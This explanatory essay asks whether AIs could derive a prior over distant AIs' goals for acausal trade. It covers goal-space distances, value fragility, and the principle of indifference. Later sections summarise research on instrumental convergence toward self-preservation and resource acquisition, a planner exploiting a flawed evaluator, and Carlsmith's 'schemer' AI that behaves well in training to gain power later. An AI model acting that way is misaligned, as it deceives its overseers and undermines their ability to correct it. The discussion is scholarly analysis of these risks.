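# Whether a Prior over AI Goals Can Be Derived Without Observing Other Civilisations

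## The question and the argument it comes from

A prior over AI goals assigns probabilities to the goals that artificial intelligences might have, before the reasoner has observed any civilisation other than its own. The idea belongs to the theory of acausal trade, which deals with agents that try to benefit one another although they can neither meet nor communicate. The universe probably extends far beyond what anyone on Earth could ever reach, even at the speed of light. If intelligent life arises often enough, many civilisations will never be in contact with each other, and some of them may build AIs. Suppose one such AI is willing to spend part of its resources on what a distant AI wants, provided that the distant AI does the same in return. It cannot ask the distant AI what it wants, so it must guess.

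How good the guess can be depends on how goals are distributed. An agent's goal system determines which outcomes it prefers. Theorists usually model it as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers gambles with higher expected numbers. If the utility functions of AIs were spread evenly over all conceivable ones, any particular guess would be almost worthless. A guess could be more useful if most of them fell into a few clusters, meaning small regions of the space of possible goals that hold a large share of the agents or of their resources. An AI that could work out where the clusters lie would then have some idea of the other AIs' goals.

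### Trade without contact

The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program, run on the same input by computers in separate rooms. Each copy can keep one dollar or give it up, in which case the other copy receives three. Whatever the other copy does, a copy ends up one dollar richer by keeping its dollar. Under causal decision theory, an agent should weigh only what its own action causes, so each copy should keep its dollar, and both finish with one. But the two copies must make the same choice, so they can only finish with one dollar each or three dollars each. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should pick the action that would be the best news about the world, so each copy should give up its dollar. Each should also give it up under functional decision theory, where an agent should choose as though it were settling the output of its decision procedure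 everywhere that procedure runs. Philosophers still dispute which theory is right, and someone who accepts causal decision theory will see little reason to make the trades described below.

Acausal trade extends this reasoning to agents that differ from each other and want different things. Suppose one AI values time above all and another values space, and each has an even chance of starting out somewhere rich in time or somewhere rich in space. An AI can produce 10 units of value for the utility function that suits its surroundings and only 1 unit for the other. Each AI expects 5.5 units if both serve only themselves, but 10 units if each serves whichever utility function suits its surroundings, with 5 coming from its own work and 5 from the other's. Neither sees the other comply, so each relies on a prediction of what the other does. An AI disposed to cheat at the last moment gains nothing,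 because a partner that predicts well would have foreseen the cheating and never cooperated.

In this example each AI already knows the other's utility function, which makes the problem far too easy. Real goals may be arbitrary and require a complicated mix of resources, so an AI may be unable to conclude that any particular partner has a meaningful chance of existing. It could still divide its favours among many possible partners according to how probable it thinks each one is, but to do this it needs a prior over goals.

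Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) drops the requirement that partners predict one another individually. Caspar Oesterheld set out the idea in 2017, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* (2017) says it was formerly called "Multiverse-wide Superrationality". In a large enough world, many agents reason about helping strangers much as you do. Your decision to help is then evidence that they also decide to help, and some of them may be in a position to help you. The agents you help need not be the ones who help you, since A can help B while B helps C and C helps A. Cooperation is worthwhile if you gain more from agents with other values than you and the agents who share your values give up. Participants would aim at a compromise utility function, a weighted sum of many agents' utility functions that all of them would maximise under an ideal bargain. Proponents concede that nobody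 today could work out the exact values of an alien civilisation by reasoning alone. They offer broader guesses, for instance that agents who think about ECL would rather have more resources than fewer. That guess is plausible, but it leaves open what those agents would do with the resources.

### The 2012 exchange

In June 2012 jsalvatier, a user of the rationality and AI discussion site LessWrong, posted *A question about acausal trade*, a puzzle that had come up at a meetup in Seattle. The post asked what was wrong with the following argument. The universe is big, and intelligent life has many chances to arise, mostly in places too far apart for contact. Suppose that the correct decision theory is something like updateless or timeless decision theory, two forerunners of functional decision theory, and that many civilisations build AIs that follow it. These AIs start with very different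 goals because their civilisations evolved differently. Each AI studies the universe, works out a probability distribution over the goals of the others, and trades with them acausally. Since it expects a great many others, it bargains away most of its influence over its own region. Its original goal then has only a minor effect on what it does, and all the AIs act as if they had one combined utility function.

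In symbols, each AI would maximise *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ, where each *u* is one AI's utility function and each *w* is that AI's weight, set by its bargaining power. With a million equally powerful AIs, the goal an AI's own makers gave it would get one millionth of the total weight.

One reply pointed out that ordinary trade has a similar result. The Coase theorem in economics implies that perfect bargainers who face no friction reach an efficient outcome. They therefore act as if they were maximising a single welfare function, with weights that depend on what each of them owned at the start. So the conclusion may be less strange than it looks. The comparison also shows how much jsalvatier had assumed. The economist William Samuelson lists among the theorem's assumptions that the agents know each other's utility functions perfectly, and the separated AIs lack that knowledge. Which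 efficient outcome the agents reach can also depend on where they start. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) cites a proof by Hurwicz that the final allocation is independent of who starts with which rights only if the agents have quasi-linear utility, meaning that their wealth does not affect how they value the goods in question. AIs that agreed perfectly about which goals exist could therefore still settle on different compromises if they disagreed about who owns how much.

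Another commenter asked how an AI could deduce the goals of AIs it had never observed, and suggested that this would require either a universal goal system or information that travels faster than light. The method jsalvatier had in mind was more ordinary. An AI could predict what kinds of planets exist, which astronomers can already model to some degree, and then work out how life on those planets might evolve.

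This partly persuaded the objector. After considering the idea that runaway selection might lead evolution to almost any goal, the objector allowed that if the space of possible goal systems has some structure, there may be a "universally derivable distribution" of goals that an AI could find and share with all the others. But the space would need a great deal of structure. Without it, the probability of any given alien goal would be tiny compared with the evidence the AI has about its own makers' goals. The objector joked about a horror story in which humanity builds an AI that deduces a universal preference for eliminating civilisations like humanity. The reply was that, without the elimination, the story looks almost like the default outcome: people build an AI, prove that it carries out their considered wishes, and then watch it largely ignore what they thought they wanted.

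The objector replied that, to act for the sake of strangers, an AI would have to find clusters of goals that are not universal, are specific enough to act on, and are dense enough in probability not to be negligible beside humanity's own preferences, for which the AI has direct evidence. The objector did not explain why a cluster must not be universal, but the reason is presumably that an AI needs no trade to promote a goal it already has. On specificity, the objector noted that humans care a lot about methods of government, the moral status of unborn children and who may have sex with whom, but disagree about all of them. An alien reasoner that had deduced this list of topics would still not know which laws to pass on humanity's behalf. The other side objected to the density condition, arguing that a cluster with a small chance of existing might still deserve weight if, where it does exist,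 it exists in enormous numbers.

These conditions are hard to satisfy together, because the clusters must hold enough agents to be worth considering and yet differ enough from the AI's own goal to leave something to trade. In a later discussion on the same site, a critic of acausal trade posed this as a dilemma. If intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, there are so many possible goals that the expected benefit from any one group of strangers is negligible. If intelligence fixes an agent's goals completely, everyone already wants the same thing. Trade is worthwhile only between these extremes, with perhaps ten to 10³⁰ plausible sets of preferences, and the critic thought it extraordinary to suppose that the world is like that. The range is a guess unsupported by any calculation. Still, the dilemma shows that a prior over goals is useful only if goals vary much less than logic permits.

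Two further replies in 2012 bear less directly on the prior. One was that an AI would have to simulate another AI that was simulating it, which the respondent compared to putting a manhole cover through its own manhole by first placing it in a box. This regress makes it harder to predict what a partner will decide, since that decision depends on the partner's own prediction. It is less of a problem for guessing what the partner originally wanted, because its makers settled that before it began to model anyone. The other reply was that an AI makes a poor trade if it gives up its own neighbourhood for a sliver of control over the whole universe, and would do better to give up influence over distant places, which other AIs presumably care about more. If that is right, the combined utility function would leave each AI largely in control of its own neighbourhood, and much of jsalvatier's surprising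 conclusion would no longer hold. Even this more modest trade depends on a guess about unknown AIs' goals, namely that they care most about their own surroundings.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the reasoning that the commenters were testing runs as follows.

1. Possible goals form a space, and it makes sense to ask how probability is distributed over that space.
2. The probability gathers in clusters.
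3. A reasoner can find these clusters, and estimate their weight, without observing any other civilisation.
4. The clusters are specific enough for the reasoner to tell which of its actions would serve the goals in them.
5. The clusters carry enough weight, in probability or in resources, to matter beside the reasoner's own goal.
6. Therefore the reasoner should act partly for the sake of the goals in those clusters.

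The conclusion also needs the assumption that acausal trade works, which jsalvatier took for granted. Even with that assumption, each premise can fail while the earlier ones hold. Premise 2 would be true and premise 3 false if some regularity in how life develops made goals cluster, but nobody could discover that regularity from a single example. Premise 4 would fail if a reasoner could establish that most AIs want resources but learn nothing about what they want them for.

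### Three senses of "derivable"

Premise 3 is ambiguous, because "without observing any other civilisation" can mean at least three things.

On the strictest reading, a reasoner derives the prior from logic alone, without using any facts about its universe, even the laws of physics, so an agent in any possible world could carry out the same derivation. A rule that gives simpler goals more probability would be an example, if it worked.

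On a looser reading, a reasoner may use any evidence except observations of other civilisations, including physics and its own history. It can count stars, model planets, study how life evolved on its home planet and examine how its makers built it.

In the remaining sense, a prior is universally derivable if any sufficiently capable reasoner would reach it, wherever that reasoner is and whatever its own goals. This does not imply a universal goal, since every reasoner might agree on a distribution in which no two AIs have the same goal. Evidence from physics and history does not guarantee agreement, because two civilisations with different pasts may each extrapolate from their own. Agreement also does not require a proof from logic alone, because reasoners who observe the same physical laws might converge as a result of those laws.

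In 2012 jsalvatier meant derivation from physics and history, as the talk of planets and possible evolutions shows. The commenter who replied wanted a "universally derivable distribution" that an AI could share with all the others, which also requires the AIs to agree. The commenter later asked whether a mind could deduce the clusters *a priori*, by sitting in a darkened room and thinking really hard. Taken literally, that means using logic alone, but the commenter also spoke of drawing conclusions from "extremely dilute evidence" and of agents that might arise "in our universe", so the mind would presumably have some knowledge of physics. The commenter was inclined to think the deduction impossible, but added that a mind a billion times smarter might see it differently.

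How much the AIs must agree depends on the conclusion. To do a distant AI a favour, an AI needs only a decent estimate of what that AI wants. For all AIs to reach one combined utility function, as jsalvatier proposed, they must also agree on the weights in it, and evidence from physics and history may not be enough for that. Stuart Armstrong's series of posts *Acausal trade* noted that agents may start from different priors, and that even agents with the same prior may reach different beliefs once each has updated on its own existence.

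Suppose, for example, that every AI begins with even odds between two hypotheses: either 90 per cent of AIs want X and 10 per cent want Y, or the reverse. An AI that wants X, and treats itself as a random draw from all AIs, gives 90 per cent probability to the hypothesis that most AIs want X. It therefore expects 82 per cent of AIs to want X (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An AI that wants Y reasons in the same way and expects only 18 per cent to want X. Both have reasoned correctly from the same starting odds, but they would weight the compromise in nearly opposite ways.

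The AIs in jsalvatier's argument might avoid this result, because an updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its prior, before it takes into account which agent it turned out to be. Both AIs would then give X and Y equal weight. Armstrong raised a similar possibility in the introduction to *Acausal trade*. He wrote that deals made before the agents exist might reduce the problem to maximising "a universal prior utility function", but he left such deals out of his analysis. Such deals would lead the AIs to the same compromise only if the AIs started with the same prior, which is the point in question.

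## What a space of goals is and what would count as a cluster

The argument's first two premises are that possible goals form a space and that probability gathers in clusters within it. Both depend on when two goals count as the same and when they count as close. A utility function *u* gives each outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*). Agents that maximise *u*, 100*u* and *u* + 7 all make the same choices, so the three functions represent one goal. An agent that maximises −*u* has a different goal, because it ranks outcomes in the reverse order.

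If only three outcomes are possible, a utility function is a list of three numbers. Subtracting their average and rescaling the result to a standard length leaves only an angle. The possible goals therefore form a circle, apart from complete indifference, which gives every outcome the same number. Opposite points on the circle are opposite goals. With more outcomes, the circle becomes a sphere of higher dimension.

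An outcome may be the state of the world at one moment or a whole history. People seem to care about histories. In a LessWrong discussion, *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a commenter observed that people would prevent past suffering if they could. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also assigns utilities to histories. AIXI is a theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent that maximises a reward signal from its environment. The paper generalises it so that the agent can maximise any continuous utility function of its whole sequence of actions and observations.

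The space becomes enormous once outcomes can be described in this much detail. Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function over A, B and C fits these choices, but one does if "taking A when the alternative was B" counts as a separate outcome. Redescribing outcomes this way works for almost any behaviour. The commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* tried to limit the space to reasonable goals but could not find a rule for doing so. Requiring goals to be simple would exclude human values, and requiring them to be comprehensible to humans would exclude whatever an AI might arrive at by extrapolating the values of an octopus. The space therefore contains many things that nobody would ordinarily call goals, and the prior has to be chosen so that they get little weight.

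### Three kinds of distance

A set of goals has no clusters until someone chooses a distance. The simplest choice compares the numbers that two utility functions assign to each outcome, for instance by squaring the differences and adding them up. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues explained in *STARC* (2023) why this fails for reward functions, which assign a number to each step an agent takes, so that the value of a history is the total. The functions *u* and 100*u* can be very far apart although they represent the same goal, and 0.001*u* and −0.001*u* can be very close although they represent opposite goals. Putting every function on a common scale removes both faults. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance of this kind, called EPIC, which uses the correlation between two reward functions and so ignores their scale. EPIC also ignores bonuses for intermediate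 steps that do not change which course of action is best.

Goals can also be compared by the behaviour they produce. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) treats two reward functions as similar to the extent that their best policies agree, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. But agents can do the same thing for different reasons. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants staples might both spend a long time mining iron first. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two different reward functions may have the same best policy, in which case nobody could tell them apart by watching an agent that follows it.

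An AI that wants to do a stranger a favour needs to know how much the stranger loses if the AI aims at a slightly wrong goal. Let *u* be the stranger's goal, *v* the goal the AI serves by mistake, and *x*ᵥ the outcome that is best according to *v*. The loss to *u* is then

(max *u* − *u*(*x*ᵥ)) / (max *u* − min *u*).

A loss of 0 means the mistake did the stranger no harm, and a loss of 1 means it produced the worst possible outcome.

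Skalse and colleagues built a family of distances, the STARC metrics, around a stricter version of this idea. They considered the most *u* can lose when an agent switches from one policy to another that *v* ranks at least as high. They proved that a STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on this worst-case loss, so the loss is small exactly when the distance is small. Any other distance that gives both bounds must agree with theirs up to constant factors. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC metric that used the same method of scaling and measuring.

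The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions. A STARC distance also depends on how the environment responds to the agent's actions, so two goals that differ only over the use of some rare element will be close in a region without that element and may be far apart elsewhere. AIs in different regions could therefore disagree about which goals are close, even if they agreed on everything else.

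### Human values without boredom

Two goals can assign similar numbers to outcomes, yet an agent that maximises one can do very badly by the other. This idea underlies AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 claim that human value is fragile. He argued that human values have many dimensions, and that losing any one of several of these would destroy almost all the value of the future. One of his examples is boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with every human value except this one might find one optimal experience and replay it forever.

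The LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* offers a toy model in which a utility function *U* has a hundred components, such as friendship and love, and its value is the lowest of their scores. *V* is the same function with one component left out. The post leaves out autonomy, but leaving out variety would work just as well.

Suppose that in each outcome the hundred scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Variety then has the lowest score in only one outcome in a hundred, and *U* and *V* agree exactly in the other ninety-nine. Their correlation is about 0.99, so by this measure they are practically the same goal.

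Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources, and each unit raises one score by one point, starting from zero. An AI that maximises *U* spends one unit on each component, so the lowest score is 1. An AI that maximises *V* spends nothing on variety and divides its resources equally among the other ninety-nine components, which brings each of them to about 1.01. This second allocation is about 1 per cent better as measured by *V*, but it lowers *U* from 1 to 0 because the score for variety is zero.

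The high correlation gives no protection because the AI picks the outcome with the highest *V* rather than a random one, and that outcome is one of the unusual ones on which the two functions disagree. If the AI had maximised *U* instead, someone with goal *V* would have lost only 1 per cent. So in this model, an AI that guesses at a stranger's values does much less damage by including a concern the stranger lacks than by leaving out one the stranger has.

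*On the fragility of values* also describes an error that does little harm, which is to add to *U* any function *W* that always lies between 0 and 1. An AI that maximises *U* + *W* will do at most one unit worse, as measured by *U*, than an AI that maximises *U* itself. A numerical difference therefore limits the loss if it is small for every outcome the AI could bring about. Leaving out variety is disastrous because the difference is small on average but large in a few outcomes, and the AI pursues those outcomes.

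How far this applies to human values depends on whether the lowest score is a fair model of them. If *U* were the sum of the scores, leaving out variety would not lower it in this example, since a unit used for friendship would add just as much. So human values are fragile to the extent that their components cannot make up for one another. One commenter on the post objected that an AI may produce things it is not trying to maximise, as the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide. The reply was that such by-products are exceptions, since industry mass-produces only a few of the molecules that could exist.

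### Possible goals and existing agents

A cluster could be a feature of the space of possible goals or of the population of agents that actually exist. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives an example of a fact about the space. It uses a STARC distance that is 0 for goals that rank all policies the same way and 1 for goals that rank them in opposite ways. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so they are roughly unrelated. This is unsurprising, since in a space with many dimensions nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to any given one.

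It follows that a goal picked blindly from the whole space would almost certainly be useless to a given stranger. But this leaves open which goals agents actually have. Most of the Earth's land is far from any city, yet most people live in cities. Similarly, every AI in the universe might have one of a dozen goals, with the rest of the space empty. A region might also contain a huge number of slightly different utility functions that no agent has. Inferring agents' goals from facts about the space therefore requires an additional assumption about how agents come to have their goals.

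For the purposes of trade, a cluster must be a group of agents, and the distance should be the loss. One can then define a cluster by choosing a target goal *t* and a tolerance, say 10 per cent, and finding the share of agents that would lose no more than that if someone maximised *t* for them. If that share is 3 per cent, *t* marks a cluster with a weight of 3 per cent at that tolerance. Weighting agents by their resources may give a different result, because one AI with a million stars can offer more than a thousand AIs with one star each.

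The 2012 objector wanted clusters that were specific enough to act on and dense enough to matter. Under this definition, that means a low tolerance and a high share. Tolerating a greater loss raises the share but makes the favour worth less to those who receive it.

### Islands or a continent

In 2017, Oesterheld drew two hypothetical maps of the values of evolved beings, noting that nothing on them had a factual basis. One map shows small islands with a lot of empty space between them. Each island is a value system that many agents hold, and the empty space contains value systems that hardly any agents hold, such as the desire to maximise paperclips. The other map shows a single compact region in which some places are more crowded than others but few are empty.

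Suppose an AI tries to promote a stranger's values but gets them slightly wrong. If goals form isolated clusters, its target falls in the empty space between them, and if values are fragile, it has used its resources on something nobody wants. If goals instead fill one compact region, the same error leads it to promote the slightly different values of other agents, who benefit even if the intended recipient gets nothing. This is enough for evidential cooperation, which does not require an agent to help any particular partner.

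Oesterheld suspected that human values form clusters around religions, nations and political camps, and that these clusters are partly accidents of history. Many people hold the moral views of the Bible and many hold those of the Quran, while far fewer hold a mixture. But elsewhere in a large enough universe, a text like the Bible may include a requirement to fast during Ramadan. Values that form separate clusters on one planet could therefore form a continuous range across all planets. Narrowly missing a target would then matter less, but the agents would also be more spread out, so any one target might suit only a small share of them.

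This is part of Oesterheld's answer to Yudkowsky. He agreed that human values are fragile, though less so than Yudkowsky had claimed, and objected that Yudkowsky had not specified how accurately they must be copied. A future of endlessly repeated happiness may be boring, but Oesterheld considers it much better than one full of suffering. He acknowledged that this judgement might reflect his own main priority, preventing suffering. He also noted that Yudkowsky was thinking about how to make an AI care about human values at all, whereas an agent that cooperates with strangers already wants to help them and lacks only knowledge.

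Oesterheld added that people manage to help one another even though most of them cannot describe their own values in detail. But as a commenter on *On the fragility of values* remarked, people get along with an imperfect grasp of each other's values partly because they can complain and apologise. An AI that does a favour for an unreachable civilisation never learns of its mistakes, so its first guess has to be good enough. Oesterheld's best argument is therefore that the guess may suit many recipients, which holds only if the values of distant agents are close together.

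### Shared means

The best-known reason to expect some uniformity among AIs concerns the means they would use to reach their goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of many designs would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, that certain instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists Bostrom's five categories: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources.

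*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalises instrumental convergence using an agent with a randomly generated utility function, which represents ignorance about what the agent ultimately wants. Something is a convergent instrumental goal if such an agent, offered two sets of future choices, is likely to take the one that gives it more of that thing. This definition starts from a probability distribution over final goals, so instrumental convergence can hardly be the source of that distribution. According to *The Veto Variable*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that random desires make an agent only somewhat more likely to choose one way than another. An agent may also pursue power without pursuing very much of it, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes, just as most people want money but few rob banks.

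Even the strongest version of the thesis would be little help to a trading partner. If almost every AI wants resources and survival, these aims are close to universal, and the 2012 objector had asked for clusters of goals that are not. Two AIs that both want to survive also don't share a goal in the way that AIs with the same final goal do, because each wants its own survival. Neither can protect or supply the other at a distance. Each can only use its own resources to make something the other values, which requires knowing the other's final goal.

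Oesterheld gives an example in which wanting the same means is not enough to make trade worthwhile. A queen in one universe wants only paperclips, a king in another wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel. They want the same raw material and may behave alike until they start manufacturing. But if neither product can be made from the other, every ton of steel the queen uses for staples is a ton she can't use for paperclips, so they gain nothing by trading even though each knows exactly what the other wants. Convergence on the same means may still be useful to an AI that has not yet worked out what strangers want. Since steel and computing power are useful for most purposes, it can accumulate them first and decide later whom to benefit.

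### Whether agents have determinate goals

So far the discussion has assumed that every agent has a goal, even if nobody knows what it is. Belrose and Pope question this assumption in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay mainly against predicting AIs' goals by counting the possible ones. They distinguish goal realism, the view that a goal is a real thing inside an agent that explains its behaviour, from goal reductionism, the view that to speak of a goal is only to classify patterns of behaviour. In a simple version of realism, an agent has a slot that contains the goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. Under reductionism, which Belrose and Pope favour, an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and observers may or may not find it convenient to sum these up as a goal.

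Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce a separate slot for goals, because an engine that could serve any goal would need a lot of information that its current goal doesn't require. They also doubt that we could tell what a system is trying to do from an explicit objective inside it. Their example is a hospital program that uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the program considers enough plans, they expect it to choose one that exploits the second network's quirks, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They do not expect it to scheme creatively to prevent lawsuits.

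Their essay also discusses a puzzle about frogs from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but where most small black dots are flies, snapping at black dots would feed it equally well. Fodor thought that natural selection could not determine whether the frog is aiming at flies or at black dots, and he saw this as a problem for Darwin's theory. Belrose and Pope think there is no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at, so there is nothing for selection to determine.

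This matters for acausal trade because a distant AI that wanted to help the frog would have to decide whether to make flies or black dots. If reductionists are right, even complete knowledge of the frog might not settle the question, and an AI whose goals were equally indefinite would be hard to help. The premise that clusters are specific enough to act on would then fail because the goals themselves would not be specific enough.

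Under reductionism, a prior over goals would still be about something, namely patterns of behaviour, including what AIs tend to bring about and what they would do in situations they have not yet met. Belrose and Pope think this makes AIs easier to predict, since an AI's training data already illustrate the behaviour it will learn. This helps little if the reasoner has never observed another civilisation, because it would have to predict the training data as well.

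The doubt is probably less serious for the agents most relevant to trade. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes the claim that the first human-level AIs will behave as if they maximise a utility function from the same claim about much more capable AIs, and suggests that the pressures towards consistent preferences grow with capability. Those pressures are disputed, and the same discussion includes an argument about which of the theorems used to argue for them apply. But an AI that bargains over the contents of distant galaxies must at least be able to compare one galaxy with another. If it does so consistently, a utility function describes which trades it would accept, whether or not anything inside it should be called a goal.

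## Equal probability for every goal

An AI that knows nothing about the goals of distant AIs might treat all possible goals as equally probable. It would be applying the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to think any of them more likely than the others. The rule gives sensible answers for dice and lottery tickets, where the possibilities are obvious.

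In other cases, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives the example of a book of unknown colour. If red gets a probability of 1/2 because the book is either red or not red, then black and blue also get 1/2 each by the same reasoning, and the three probabilities add up to more than 1. One could make the same mistake about goals. An AI either wants only paperclips or it doesn't, but it can't be true that half of all AIs want only paperclips, half want only staples and half want only stamps.

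### Infinitely many goals

The obvious remedy is a uniform distribution, which lists every goal separately and gives each the same probability, but this is impossible if the list contains every goal that a finite text can describe. Such a list, with the shortest texts first, never ends, and the probabilities must add up to 1. If each goal had a probability of one in a trillion, the first two trillion goals would have a total probability of 2. Any other positive probability would also eventually give a total above 1. If each goal had a probability of zero, the total would be zero.

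This argument assumes that the probabilities of separate items add up even when there are infinitely many of them. The statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected that assumption, and without it every goal can have probability zero while the whole list has probability 1. But any finite set of goals then also has probability zero, so an AI would have no reason to do a favour for agents with those goals.

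Goals that vary continuously have the opposite problem, because there are too many uniform distributions to choose from. Suppose that all AIs want art and knowledge, and differ only in how they divide their concern between them, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on art and 1 − *w* on knowledge. If *w* is uniformly distributed, the probability that an AI puts a weight of more than 0.9 on art is 10 per cent. But *w*² also runs from 0 to 1 and describes the same goals. If *w*² is uniformly distributed, the probability is 19 per cent, because *w* is more than 0.9 when *w*² is more than 0.81. The two weights can also be drawn as an arrow on a graph, with knowledge on one axis and art on the other. If the angle of the arrow is uniformly distributed, the probability is about 7 per cent. Someone who knows nothing about *w* knows nothing about *w*² or the angle either, so ignorance gives no reason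 to prefer one of these answers.

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic example of this problem in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. If you join two random points on the circumference, the answer is 1/3. If you pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If you pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint, the answer is 1/4.

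*Against Self-Location* (2024) illustrates the paradox with a needle. One can be indifferent about the angle between the needle and the vertical, or about the vertical distance between the needle's ends. The probability that this distance is more than half the needle's length is 2/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. The paper argues that such examples undermine the idea that rationality alone requires indifference. These examples matter even when a problem comes with a finite list of outcomes, because the list may be the wrong one.

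The rule's success with dice does little to support applying it to AI goals. As Belrose and Pope point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dice land on each face equally often because people design them to. Someone who assigned equal probability to every orientation a die could have in three dimensions would expect it to come to rest on a corner quite often.

### Attempts to repair the principle

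The philosopher Michael Huemer writes that the most common response to these paradoxes is probably to declare the principle false. Others have tried to restrict it so that it gives only one answer.

In 1973 the physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that Bertrand's question has a definite answer. The question does not specify the circle's size or exact position, so the answer should stay the same if someone shrinks the circle or moves it slightly. Of the three methods, only choosing a random point on a radius meets this condition, so the answer is 1/2.

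The closest equivalent for goals is to require that the prior stay the same when two outcomes swap places. If a reasoner knows nothing that distinguishes paperclips from staples, it should not expect more AIs to want one than the other. But many priors meet this condition. The reasoner could draw each outcome's value independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, from a bell curve, or from a distribution in which a few outcomes are worth a million times as much as the rest. These three priors describe very different populations. Under the first, most agents would be almost as happy with many other outcomes as with their favourite, while under the third, an agent might care about practically nothing except its favourite.

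The condition also depends on which outcomes are on the list. If there are three outcomes, A, B and C, each has a 1/3 chance of being a given AI's favourite. If the reasoner then distinguishes two versions of A, the chance that the AI's favourite is some version of A rises to 1/2. Outcomes can be described in as much detail as one likes, so the condition has the same problem as the red book example.

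Huemer proposes that if one variable explains another, one should be indifferent only about the explanatory variable. This doesn't settle the example of art and knowledge, where neither *w* nor *w*² explains the other. It is more useful for real AIs, whose goals depend on how their makers built them. What the makers chose to build depends in turn on how they evolved. If Huemer is right, a reasoner should be indifferent about something near the start of this chain, such as the initial conditions of planets, and then work out which goals result. This is close to what jsalvatier suggested in 2012. The probabilities of the goals would come mostly from what the reasoner knows about planets, evolution and engineering, and there would be no reason to expect them to be equal.

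### Counting arguments about AI goals

The most detailed dispute about indifference over goals concerns AIs built on Earth. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith asked how likely training is to produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training only in order to gain power later.

Suppose a company trains an AI by rewarding it for collecting gold coins. An AI that isn't scheming will get a high score only if it wants gold coins, the reward itself, or something closely tied to them. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because it would collect the coins anyway to stop the company from changing that goal. Many more possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore get high scores so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

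Carlsmith called this the strict counting argument and gave it little weight, since it assumes that training is equally likely to select any AI with a high score. Training usually works by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters to improve its score, and this process may favour some kinds of AI over others. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every goal that doesn't lead to scheming. If each step of training can eliminate half of the remaining goals, a hundred extra steps are enough to make up the difference, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith also noted that there seem to be infinitely many possible goals, so comparing them requires a measure, which is a rule for how much of the space each set of goals takes up, rather than a count. The example of art and knowledge shows how much can depend on the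 choice of measure.

Carlsmith was more persuaded by what he called the hazy counting argument. According to this argument, there seem to be many ways for an AI to end up as a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids it. He compared this to guessing where Bob had dinner in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If you don't know which food Bob prefers, the ratio is some evidence that he had Chinese food, but weaker evidence than if he had picked a restaurant at random. Carlsmith admitted that the hazy argument was unprincipled. He estimated the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent, assuming that the AI has goals and understands its situation.

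In 2024 Belrose and Pope put the probability at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. They parodied the counting argument by applying it to a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits each. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10 to the power of 430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. The network trained on 992 examples. About 10 to the power of 430,096,561 of the possible assignments match all 992 examples, but nearly all of these are wrong for nearly every other pair. By a rough calculation, only about 1 in 10 to the power of 185 million of them is right for even half of the other pairs. If training were equally likely to pick any assignment that fits the examples, no network would learn to add. In practice, networks correctly add pairs of numbers that were not in their training examples.

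Networks can represent the bad assignments. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These networks often had parameters close to those that ordinary training finds.

Another explanation, from a commenter on the essay, is that simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters. Someone who assigns equal probability to every function will therefore expect networks to fail on new examples, while someone who assigns equal probability to every parameter setting may expect them to succeed. Both apply the principle of indifference to the same networks, as in Bertrand's paradox, and it took experiments to find out who was closer to the truth.

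Carlsmith replied that the hazy argument would have given substantial probability to networks failing on new examples, but that this would have been reasonable before anyone had tested them. If you learn that Bob went golfing last week in a city with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, you learn something about how he likes to spend his free time but not much about where he eats. Carlsmith also asked what critics of indifference would use instead. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer and there is no other evidence, it is natural to give each resident about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to work like a die.

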